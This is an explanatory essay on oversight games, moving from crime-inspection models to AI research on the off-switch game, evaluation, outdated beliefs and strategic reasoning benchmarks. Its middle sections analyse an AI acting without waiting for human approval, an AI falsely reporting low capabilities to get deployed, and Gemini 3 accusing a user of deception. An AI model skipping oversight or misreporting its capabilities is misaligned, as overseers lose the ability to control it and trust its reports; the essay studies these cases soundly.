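Weissing and Ostrom (1991) agreed that one should not treat an opponent like the weather, but found that Tsebelis's result about payoffs holds only in some cases. The result assumes that the overseer is free to inspect more often, so it can fail when staff is limited. Suppose the overseer in the example has only enough staff to inspect 10% of the time. With a penalty of 4, a violation is then worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so everyone violates and the overseer inspects as often as it can. If the penalty rises to 12, universal violation is no longer an equilibrium. Violations fall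 to 20%, and the overseer needs to inspect only about 8% of the time.

It also assumes that the overseer cannot commit to an inspection rate. Suppose that the 5 an inspection is worth is the harm it prevents. In equilibrium, the overseer then loses 1 on average. If it could commit to inspecting 21% of the time, and everyone knew this, nobody would violate and it would lose only 0.21. With such a commitment, a higher penalty would reduce the inspections needed for full compliance. With the penalty at 9, inspecting 11% of the time would be enough.

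Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), in *Crime and Punishment*, debated whether a single meeting between two players is an adequate model. Bianco thought the game should be repeated. An overseer that expects to meet the same people again might keep inspecting after violations have stopped, for much the same reason that Selten's chain store might fight its early competitors.

People may also fail to reason as the model requires. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes the equilibrium as the outcome of each side trying to outsmart the other. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) bases the conclusion in its title on two laboratory experiments. If inspectors do not fully anticipate how a penalty will change behaviour, they will not cut their inspections by enough to cancel its effect.

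### What people think the risk is

In equilibrium, people know how often the overseer inspects. In practice, penalties are usually public but inspection rates often are not. Someone who hears that a fine has gone up must guess whether inspections have become more or less frequent. The overseer may be checking more often because it is more worried about violations, or less often because it is relying on the higher fine.

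For *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,500 people in 54 large urban American counties by telephone about levels of punishment and compared their answers with official data (Crime and Justice Research Alliance, *Gary Kleck*). *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, a later article that defends their finding, describes the association between perceived and actual risk as negligible. The perceptions of people who commit crimes did not differ significantly from those of people who don't.

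In another study with a survey of the same size, Kleck and a co-author expected people to think arrest more likely where there were more police. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that people in counties with a large police presence thought it slightly *less* likely, although the correlations were weak. Counties may hire more police because they have a lot of unsolved crime, so this does not show that police make people feel safer about committing crimes.

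*Arrested Development*, a review of the theory of deterrence, cites several tests, including Kleck's, of whether actual and perceived risks are correlated, and says that none found evidence that they are. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) also found that people's ideas of how certain, severe and swift punishment is matched the facts poorly. These studies compare perceptions with average levels of punishment, so they don't show whether a burglar knows the risk in a particular street. But they give little support to a model in which the public notices when the police change their patrols.

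In the inspection game, suppose people hold different, fixed beliefs about how often the overseer inspects, and never learn the true rate. With a penalty of 4, a person violates if they think the chance of an inspection is below 20%. With a penalty of 9, they violate only if they think it is below 10%. Raising the penalty therefore deters everyone whose estimate lies between the two, and they stay deterred even if the overseer stops inspecting. Tsebelis's result no longer holds because people never learn that inspections have dropped, so they don't respond to the change.

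However, a penalty can deter people only if they know about it, and the 2022 study suggests that they may be wrong about the penalty as well. *Arrested Development* quotes the criminologist Daniel Nagin making the general point that even if people's perceptions of risk affect whether they commit crimes, a policy can deter crime only if it changes those perceptions.

There are thus two different explanations for why a higher penalty might have no effect on crime. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, points out that many field studies have failed to find the expected effect, and that game theory can explain this by how inspectors respond. That explanation requires would-be offenders to track the inspectors' behaviour well. The surveys suggest instead that they may track it too poorly to know what has changed. Given the evidence about perceptions, I find the second explanation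 more plausible for ordinary crime. The first may fit better where a few well-informed companies deal with the same inspectors year after year.

### An assistant with an off switch

In the inspection game, the two sides want different things. An overseer can also have trouble with an agent that shares its aims if the agent knows things the overseer does not. Researchers have studied this problem using AI systems that assist a person who can switch them off.

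In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, in which an AI assistant is considering a single action. As Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human, who then either lets it act or switches it off. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on how much the human likes the result, and only the human knows how much that is.

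For example, suppose the AI could book a trip, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the trip is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Booking at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits, the human will approve a good trip and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 7 on average. Waiting is best because the AI is unsure what the human wants and the human will decide correctly. If the AI were certain that the human wanted the trip, it would gain nothing by waiting.

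The argument assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. In practice, an AI may have read files or sensor data that the human has not seen. Garber and colleagues therefore changed the game so that each side observes only part of the situation.

### The file-deletion example

A human wants to delete some files with an AI's help. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has obtained code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. Only the AI knows which. The table shows what both get if the code runs. If it does not run, both get 0.

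| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose first that the AI always waits. The human then learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth an average of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it run. The two versions are equally likely, so the pair get 1 on average.

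Now suppose the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The human makes the same choices as before.

| Situation | AI always waits | AI waits only with modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, legacy code | 0 | 3 |
| Version 1.0, modern code | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2.0, legacy code | −1 | −1 |
| Version 2.0, modern code | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 7/4 |

The whole gain comes from the first row, where a human who cannot see the code would have stopped legacy code that was right for her computer. She was right to be cautious, because for all she knew the code might have crashed the computer. Garber and colleagues show that the pair can do no better than the second policy. An AI may therefore have an incentive not to wait for the human, even when she is perfectly rational and it wants exactly what she wants.

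The incentive would disappear if the AI could tell her, before she decided, whether it had seen "legacy" or "modern". She would then run the code only when it matched her system, and the pair would get (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average, even if the AI always waited.

Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the human knows everything the AI knows, or the AI can tell her all of it, there is a best policy in which the AI always waits. If the AI knows everything the human knows, there is a best policy in which it never waits, because she has nothing to add. This holds even if neither knows the whole situation.

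### Why more information can mean less deference

The AI can always wait when the human knows everything, but a second example shows that it does not necessarily wait more often as she learns more. This example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code, A and B. As before, the AI sees only the code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
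| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 1, running code of an unknown kind is worth −0.75 on average, so she stops it. If it is a 2, she lets it run. The best policy is for the AI always to wait, which gives the pair an average of 1. If the AI ran code A without waiting, the average would fall to 5/6.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the AI still always waited, she would stop the code on version 1.0 and allow it on the other two, and the pair would get 7/6. They can do better if the AI runs code A at once and waits only with code B. She then stops code B on version 1.0 and allows it otherwise, so the code runs in every case except the one that loses 5, and the pair gets 4/3.

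The extra digit let her make much better decisions about code B, because she could now tell the version on which it is harmful from the version on which it works. To use the digit, she needs to know that the code is B whenever the AI asks her, and the AI can tell her this only by not asking about A. When the AI waits for her answer, it is therefore sending her a message as well as requesting permission, and the best way to use that message can change when she learns more.

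Similar things can happen when the AI knows less, or when it can send more messages. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which an AI that always waits will hardly ever wait once it can send one more message. The extra message is still useful, because the pair's best average payoff never falls when either of them gets more information or can say more.

That guarantee depends on the human understanding what the AI's choice to wait reveals. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what that choice reveals, much like the cursed buyer who learns nothing from an owner's willingness to sell. Giving such a human more information can lower the pair's payoff. It can also still make the AI wait less, so the AI's use of waiting as a message isn't the only cause of that effect.

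### What the result assumes

Garber and colleagues compare the best policies available to the pair, and do not report how existing AI systems behave. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise. They also make several assumptions, which they share with the original game:

- **The human and the AI have the same payoffs.** The second policy in the first example is good for the human only because of this. If the AI valued something else, its better knowledge of the code would be no reason for her to let it decide. Even a shared payoff may leave out some of what people care about, so Garber and colleagues do not claim that the policy with the highest payoff is always desirable.
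- **Asking the human is free.** In the travel example, waiting was worth 3 more than booking at once. If an interruption cost the human more than 3, the AI would do better to go ahead. In 2022 Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed that the original game's main results need free feedback.
- **They meet only once.** Over several rounds, the human could learn from the results what the AI had known, and both could choose actions partly for what they would teach the other.

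The human is also rational, and both sides know the rules of the game.

### When the overseer does not take a question as a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) drops the second and third of these assumptions. In its main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is sound, which the human operator cannot see from the floor. Only the operator knows how much she minds accidents and delays.

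The fast grasp is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound, and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a bad bracket. The robot can go ahead or ask her first, but asking lowers the payoff by 100. If it asks, she can let it go ahead or stop it, and a stopped grasp is worth 0.

Suppose that the bracket is bad and the robot asks. An operator who treats the question as routine will use her original estimate, by which the grasp is worth

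0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

She lets it go ahead. A robot that foresees this will not spend 100 on a question that changes nothing. The load will probably fall, even though the two share a goal, the robot knows about the danger, and she could stop the grasp.

It would not happen if both understood that the robot asks only when the bracket is bad. She could then infer from the question that the grasp is worth −840, and she would stop it. The robot cannot be sure that she would, because some operators would accept the risk for speed. If it thinks there is an even chance that she would rather stop, asking about a bad bracket gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Since brackets are bad 30% of the time, asking only about bad ones is worth 96 per grasp.

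How often brackets are bad affects what the arrangement is worth, but not whether the robot should ask about a bad one. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12%. Without the shared understanding, she will stop the robot when it asks only if she already thought the chance of a bad bracket was above 34%. Avoidable harm therefore occurs when danger is real but the overseer thinks it fairly unlikely.

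Tong considers two ways the operator could learn over repeated rounds. One is from accidents. A bad bracket makes the robot topple the stack or drop the item 90% of the time, and a sound one never does, so a single accident convinces her. The other is for the robot to ask whenever it sees a bad bracket, even though she ignores the first question. If she takes that question into account from the next round on, the robot loses 100 once without preventing anything, but its later questions work.

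Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the later rounds matter. If a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now, the chance that she would want to stop must exceed about 13% rather than 12%. The comparison is only with a robot that never asks. Tong does not work out the best policy, which might combine both kinds of learning.

The robot's question is credible here because the robot shares the operator's goals and loses 100 by asking. If she had reason to doubt its goals, she would be more like the country that hears its rival claim to be strong, and could learn less from what the robot chose to tell her.

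### An AI that is wrong about its evaluator

Tong's robot is unsure how much the operator minds accidents, but it has no false beliefs about her. An agent under oversight can also be wrong about what its overseer sees or wants. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example in which a human evaluates an AI and then decides whether to deploy it.

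The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It knows its own level and reports either high or low. The human can see its capabilities directly and is testing whether its report is honest. She gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The AI gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she does not.

The AI, however, thinks she is testing for dangerous capabilities and has only its report to go on. It believes she gets 1 for deploying an AI with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities. The AI underestimates what its overseer knows, whereas the experiments on information projection found that people often assume an overseer knows what they know.

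In the actual evaluation, the human's best policy is to deploy the AI if and only if its report is true, so an honest AI would always get 1. But because the AI's model of the evaluation is mistaken, it expects her to deploy it whenever it reports low capabilities, so it always reports low capabilities.

| The AI's capabilities | Probability | Payoff from an honest report | Payoff from always reporting "low" |
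|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.8 |

The AI expects a payoff of 1 and gets 0.8. The human also averages only 0.9 instead of 1, because she turns down the AI in one case out of ten. She would gain by telling the AI what she can see and what she is testing, provided it believed her, whereas the challenger with a secret informant gained from its rival's ignorance.

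The AI's model is misspecified because it assigns the true evaluation zero probability. Suppose instead that an AI with high capabilities assigned probability *r* to the true evaluation and 1 − *r* to its mistaken version of the evaluation. An honest report would be worth *r* − (1 − *r*) = 2*r* − 1, and a false one 1 − 2*r*. Honesty would be better if *r* were above one half, meaning the AI thought it more likely than not that the evaluator could see its capabilities. Language models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, but an AI that suspects a test can still be wrong about what the test is for.

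### Diagrams for agents with different pictures of the game

Foxabbott and colleagues represent the example with influence diagrams, in which circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. A solid arrow shows that one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the decision maker can see. The diagram of the true evaluation has a dotted arrow from the AI's capabilities to the human's decision. The diagram of what the AI believes about the evaluation lacks that arrow and has a different payoff for the human.

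An ordinary influence diagram for several agents assumes it is common knowledge that the diagram is right. Foxabbott and colleagues instead use a set of diagrams, and attach to each one the probabilities that every agent gives to the diagrams in the set. Their example needs only two diagrams, one true and one false. The human is certain of the true diagram and knows that the AI believes the false one, while the AI is certain of the false diagram and thinks it is common knowledge. Because each diagram comes with everyone's beliefs, these facts also determine every higher level of belief.

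No common prior could produce these beliefs, so Harsanyi's lottery cannot represent this game. Under a common prior, the AI could rule out the true evaluation only if it had observed something inconsistent with it or if the prior gave that evaluation zero probability. The AI believes the same thing whichever diagram is right, so it has observed nothing of the kind. The prior would therefore have to give the true evaluation zero probability, but then the human could not believe in it either. In a precise mathematical sense, almost all combinations of beliefs that players could hold are inconsistent with a common prior.

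### What equilibrium means without a common prior

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that games like this still have equilibria, at least when the games are finite and players remember what they have seen and done. But they argue that these equilibria can be poor predictions.

The reason is that a strategy has to cover what the human would do in the evaluation the AI imagines, as well as in the real one. The human is certain that the imagined evaluation is not happening, so she believes that what she would do in it has no effect on her payoff. Any behaviour there can therefore be part of a best response, including deploying AIs at random. If she did that, the AI's report would make no difference in the imagined evaluation, so always reporting low capabilities would also be a best response, and the two strategies would form an equilibrium.

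But the AI thinks that the human believes in the imagined evaluation. If she did, she should always deploy an AI that always reports low capabilities, because this would give her 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. So in the equilibrium, the AI expects her to act against what it believes are her interests, and nothing explains why it would.

Foxabbott and colleagues propose to limit the depth of beliefs and work upwards from the bottom, as level-*k* models do. In the example, this takes four steps:

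1. Assume that the AI thinks that the human expects an honest report.
2. In the imagined evaluation, her best response is to deploy the AI if and only if it reports low capabilities.
3. The AI's best response to that is always to report low capabilities.
4. The human, who knows how the AI sees things, expects this. She looks at its real capabilities and deploys it only if its report is true.

This gives the AI its average of 0.8, and at every step the agent chooses a best response to what it believes. But the first step is an assumption, and the answer can depend on it. If the AI thought the human expected it to always report low capabilities, it would conclude that she would always deploy it. It would then expect 1 whatever it reported, so the method would not predict its report. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's models of other agents have the same weakness at their lowest level.

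### What a test can show the evaluator

The human in this example can see the AI's capabilities, but evaluators usually have to infer them from test answers. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks how much a test can reveal when the evaluator's perception is limited.

The theory describes each agent by a partition of the inputs into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. For example, a music teacher who can hear the difference between notes a semitone apart, but not a quarter-tone apart, may put two notes a quarter-tone apart in the same group. A student with a sharper ear would put them in different groups.

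Mahran's main device is the echo test. The evaluator presents an input and accepts any reply that it cannot distinguish from that input. In the example, the teacher plays a note and the student has to play it back. A student who hears C and C sharp as the same note must give both the same response, so at least one response will sound wrong to the teacher. If the teacher tries every note and the student always passes, the student can hear every difference that the teacher can.

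The test cannot show whether the student hears more than the teacher does. A student who hears only what the teacher hears can pass, and so can one who hears quarter-tones, because the teacher cannot grade a question about quarter-tones. A pass therefore gives only a lower bound on what the student can tell apart. Mahran proves that no other test the evaluator can grade would raise this bound, as long as the evaluator can recognise at least one acceptable reply to each input.

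Researchers already knew that tests give only a lower limit on what an AI system can do. Their usual explanation was that the testers might not have asked in the right way. Mahran adds another reason, which is the evaluator's own limited ability. If a judge cannot tell a correct proof from one with a subtle gap, its verdicts cannot establish whether a model can, no matter how many proofs the judge grades. The judge cannot discover this limit by examining the two proofs separately, because they look equally good to it.

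A sharper evaluator can raise the floor, and so can a second one that notices different things. A colleague who was good at rhythm would add to what the music teacher could establish, even if they were poor at pitch, but one with an identical ear would add nothing.

The result concerns what a model can tell apart, which is necessary for a skill but does not guarantee it. A tape recorder would pass the teacher's test but cannot write a tune. The theory also assumes that the examinee remembers nothing between questions, and a full pass requires the evaluator to try every relevant input. With a language model, an evaluator can try only a tiny share of them, so a pass in practice supports an even weaker conclusion than the theorem allows.

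## Out-of-date beliefs in language models

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can misjudge people because its information about the world is out of date. It learns from a huge collection of text, which its developers stop adding to on a date called the training cutoff. Training stores what it learns in billions of numbers, which normally stay fixed while people use the model for a year or more. The model has no information about who has taken office since the cutoff or what newer AI systems can do unless someone includes this in its prompt or lets it search the web.

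Out-of-date beliefs matter more because many language models can't accurately report how old their information is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares its own estimates of models' knowledge cutoffs with the dates developers published and the dates the models gave when asked. For some models, it finds two possible cutoffs.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Benchmark's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
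| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April or August 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 or December 2024 |
| Command A | July 2024 | June 2024 | February 2023 or April 2024 |

A likely reason for the early answers is that people keep writing about events long after they happen, so little of the training text covers the last months before a cutoff.

### Two ways to measure the year a model assumes

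Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's assumed year in two ways.

The first method uses verb tense. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and measured how likely it was to produce each of several verbs next. If "was" and "were" together are more likely than "is", "are" and "will" together, the model is treating 1960 as past. They repeated this for other years. The year implied by tense is the first year for which the present and future verbs are more likely.

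The second way was to ask the model for the current year using ten prompts, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year, and average the answers.

The tense measure came within 0.85 years of the training cutoff, on average, for 13 models that had learned only to continue text. The year a model states becomes reliable after developers train it further on examples of instructions and good replies. Before this stage, a small version of the open model OLMo 2 gave very different years for different prompts, averaging 2011. Afterwards it always answered 2023, which matched its cutoff.

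The researchers then tried to change the year by starting the prompt with "The current year is" and a target year. They tested all 351 targets from 1900 to 2250 on a small OLMo 2 model that they had trained with similar lines. The stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, and the year implied by tense matched it in six cases (1.7%). Even those six are weak evidence that the prompt worked, because the year implied by tense always stayed between 2019 and 2030 and so could match only targets already close to the model's own year.

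Van Adrichem and colleagues explain the difference by how the model learns and stores the year its verb tenses imply and the year it states. The model learns which tense goes with which year from vast numbers of ordinary sentences, and seems to look up the tense much as it looks up other facts. When the researchers replaced a small part of the model's internal activity for one year with the corresponding part for another, the verb changed to suit the new year. A line in the prompt barely changes these associations. The stated year is less deeply embedded, as the researchers found no consistent mechanism behind it and a model can learn to take it from the prompt.

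Editing the model's stored numbers directly did not update both years either. An edit aimed at tense moved the implied year to 2223, but the model still gave 2022 when asked. An edit aimed at the stated year changed that year but not the implied one.

The size of the gap varies a lot between models.

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Year implied by tense matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 15.7% |
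| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

All of these are fairly small open models, and the test measures only which verbs they choose. It doesn't show whether a model makes worse decisions when its tenses imply an old year. But the results mean that a model's correct answer about the date is poor evidence that its other beliefs are up to date.

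### How Gemini 3 came to distrust a user

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model's training data went up only to 2024, and at first it had no internet connection (Digital Watch, *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*). When Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025 and tried to prove it, the model rejected his evidence and suggested that he was deliberately misleading it (The Hans India, *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*). Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

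One can reconstruct the inference like this:

1. The model's information ended in 2024, and it treated 2024 as the present.
2. Karpathy offered evidence that it was 2025.
3. If it was still 2024, his evidence could not be genuine.
4. Someone who keeps offering false evidence is probably not making an innocent mistake.
5. So he was trying to deceive it.

Only the first step is clearly wrong. The rest is sensible reasoning from an old belief that the model treated as current, and it leads to a false belief about another agent's intentions.

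An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first step. Suppose a model thinks that 2% of users would fake evidence of a later date and that the others are honest. It gives a probability of only 0.001 to the year being 2025. After it sees evidence for 2025, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user is faking as

(0.999 × 0.02) / (0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001) = 0.95.

A second model makes the same assumptions about users' honesty but accounts for the usual gap between a training cutoff and a conversation, so it starts with a probability of 0.6 that the year is 2025. Given the same evidence, it assigns a probability of about 0.01 that the user is faking.

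Searching the web helps because a user can't easily fake the results. But whoever set up a test could fake them, so a model that suspects it is being tested can dismiss the results as fake. In February 2026, one user published parts of Gemini 3's written reasoning from conversations in which it could search. Gemini 3 described news from 2026 as probably simulated, considered whether it was being tested, and took a prompt that gave the correct date as further support for these suspicions. It still gave reasonable answers nearly every time.

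All of this evidence is anecdotal. It consists of one researcher's posts, which news sites repeated, and a few reports from other users. People tend to post strange conversations rather than ordinary ones, so nobody can tell from these posts how often the model behaved this way.

A model that is wrong about the date doesn't always become suspicious either. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes how the earlier model had the same false belief about the date but attributed the 2025 dates it saw to an innocent error in the user's computer clock.

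There is little evidence on whether later models behave differently. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (January 2026) reported chatbots' answers when asked whether 2027 was next year. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's latest model at the time, said no and then corrected itself, while Gemini 3 answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is slightly older than Gemini 3, also said no at first but gave the correct date in the same reply. None of the quoted answers accused the user of anything. These are single conversations too, and no controlled test seems to have measured how often newer models mistake true news for deception.

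### Memories that no longer hold

Gemini 3 rejected new information that contradicted its older beliefs. An assistant can also accept new information but fail to see which of its older beliefs that information undermines. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with assistants that have a long record of conversations with one user.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant should work out that they can't cycle for now. The researchers ask about each change in three ways.

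| Kind of question | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | Recognises that the old memory no longer holds |
| With a false premise | Since the user rides every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Corrects the premise |
| Indirect | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | Leaves out cycling without a reminder |

The test has 400 such scenarios and 1,200 questions. An AI system drafted the scenarios and human experts edited them. The researchers placed the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, in records of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Another AI system marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human markers 95.8% of the time.

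The best model got 55.2% right. Models often accepted an outdated premise in a question, and often found the new information in the record but gave advice that ignored it. The systems tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so current scores may be higher.

Some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. A careful assistant might keep both possibilities open and ask.

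Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that revises its memories when new information arrives, instead of waiting for a question. When the user mentions the broken leg, such a system would look for memories that depend on the user's health and mark the one about cycling as out of date.

### Tests of beliefs about beliefs

To predict what people will do, an assistant may also need to know whose information is out of date. Suppose Amy and Ben watch someone put a cake in a cupboard. Ben leaves, and Amy watches someone move the cake to the fridge. If Amy knows that Ben has heard nothing since, she thinks he still believes the cake is in the cupboard.

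Researchers test language models with stories like this and add people to the questions to make them harder, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these questions are easier than they look. If everyone watched the last move together and knew that the others were watching, the right answer is the cake's actual location, however many people the question names.

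They measure a question's real difficulty by building it up one person at a time. For the question about Amy and Ben, they first find the latest event that determines what Amy thinks, which is when the cake is moved to the fridge. Then they find the latest event that determines what she thinks Ben thinks, which is when the cake is put in the cupboard. Because these events are different, the question is second-order. If Ben had stayed, the same event would have determined both, and the question would have counted as first-order.

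Most of the hardest questions in three older tests failed this check. Only 36.2% passed in ToMi and 6.6% in ExploreToM, both of which go up to second order. In Hi-ToM, which goes up to fourth order, only 3 of 120 passed. For 85% of those 120, the right answer was also the object's actual location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

The researchers wrote a new test, HOPTOM, in which every main question needs a separate event for each person it names. It has 1,000 main questions, 200 at each order. The table gives the percentage that each of four models got right when answering directly.

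| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The new test may also have a shortcut. Answers to fifth-order questions tend to come from the start of the story, so a model can get some right by naming an early location. The researchers suggest this may be why two of the models did slightly better on fifth-order questions than on fourth-order ones.

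People also found the questions hard, getting 33.3% right overall in a small pilot and about 9% at the two highest orders. They could not reread the stories, so their scores are not directly comparable with the models'. At fourth order, people got 6.7% of the main questions right but 41.7% of a set that allowed shortcuts, which supports the complaint about the older tests.

Models did much better when a program did part of the reasoning. In the researchers' own method, a model reads the story once and lists who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then works out the answers from the list. On the half of the test written as narratives, the four models averaged 76.6% this way, compared with 55.2% when they reasoned in writing. This suggests that models can often extract who saw what but make mistakes when they have to combine that information. The program has an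 advantage, though, because it follows the same rules the researchers used to define the right answers.

### Judging how an opponent thinks

In a game, an agent may have to judge how deeply an opponent reasons as well as what the opponent has seen. Famous games, such as guessing two-thirds of the average, are poor tests of how well a language model judges depth of reasoning, because the model may remember the usual answers from its training text. For *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) therefore designed one new game and altered three known ones, so that each depth of reasoning leads to a different move.

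In one of the altered games, each of two players asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player also gets a bonus of 24 for asking for 2 less than the other, or 8 for asking for 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70. A level-1 player does best with 68, which earns 92. Each higher level asks for 2 less, down to 50 at level 10. In the new game, the right moves are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't find them all by repeatedly subtracting the same number.

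Zhang and Sarkar tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, against opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one condition, the model read a description that conveyed how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, it saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation.

The models were accurate even against deep reasoners when they had a description, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had only past moves, by amounts that varied between games. This is surprising, because the past moves could be very informative. Under the formula Zhang and Sarkar used, a level-1 opponent with the least random variation would ask for 68 about 96% of the time in the game above, so a player could do well by responding to the most common past move, without any theory of how the opponent reasons.

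When models made mistakes, they usually took the wrong number of reasoning steps and so formed a wrong belief about the opponent, but they chose the correct response to the move they expected. They did much better when their written reasoning explicitly considered how the opponent was thinking.

Smaller models may not adjust to their opponents at all. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that they play at one fixed level of reasoning whatever their opponents do, and attributes that level to what the models learned in training to associate with that kind of game.

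### Failing to act on a belief

A model can make a good move without understanding its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a model facing a random opponent identified it correctly only 26% of the time, yet chose the best action with a probability of 87%. The best response was to defect every time, which was also a safe choice for a model unsure whom it was facing.

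The opposite can happen too. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open models in simple repeated games, a version of poker and a game about finding a hidden impostor. To separate beliefs from actions, they proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it chose a move.
2. They trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict a hidden fact from this activity, such as an opponent's card or how often the opponent plays each action.
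3. They asked the model about the same fact in words.
4. They compared the model's moves with the best moves given what the probe had found.

In four of five comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer. The models therefore contained more information about their opponents than their answers showed, and they often failed to use it. Playing the best response to the beliefs the probe found would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

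The models' beliefs gave too much weight to the first and latest moves and drifted further from Bayes' rule as a game went on. Such models could react too slowly to an opponent that changed strategy mid-game.

How much of this is a failure to act on a belief depends on what counts as a belief. The probe detects information in the model's activity, but the model may be unable to use it when choosing, in which case the problem is that it hasn't formed a usable belief. The prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print for the repeated games also requires a single-letter reply, so the model can't reason in writing. The gap might be smaller for a model that could reason in writing before choosing.

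Sobotka and colleagues found that putting correct information the models already had into the prompt changed their moves more than their internal beliefs did, but did not consistently raise their payoffs. By contrast, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, found that agents performed better on simulated household tasks and similar problems when they could ask a separate program where an object might be. The program returned its beliefs as a list of possible places, with the most likely first.

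The two results are compatible. An agent that learns that a mug is probably in the cupboard only has to look there, whereas a poker player who learns that an opponent probably has a high card still has to work out what to bet. Kumar and colleagues also wrote the rules for updating the beliefs by hand. This is much easier to do for a mug that stays where it is than for an opponent who adapts.
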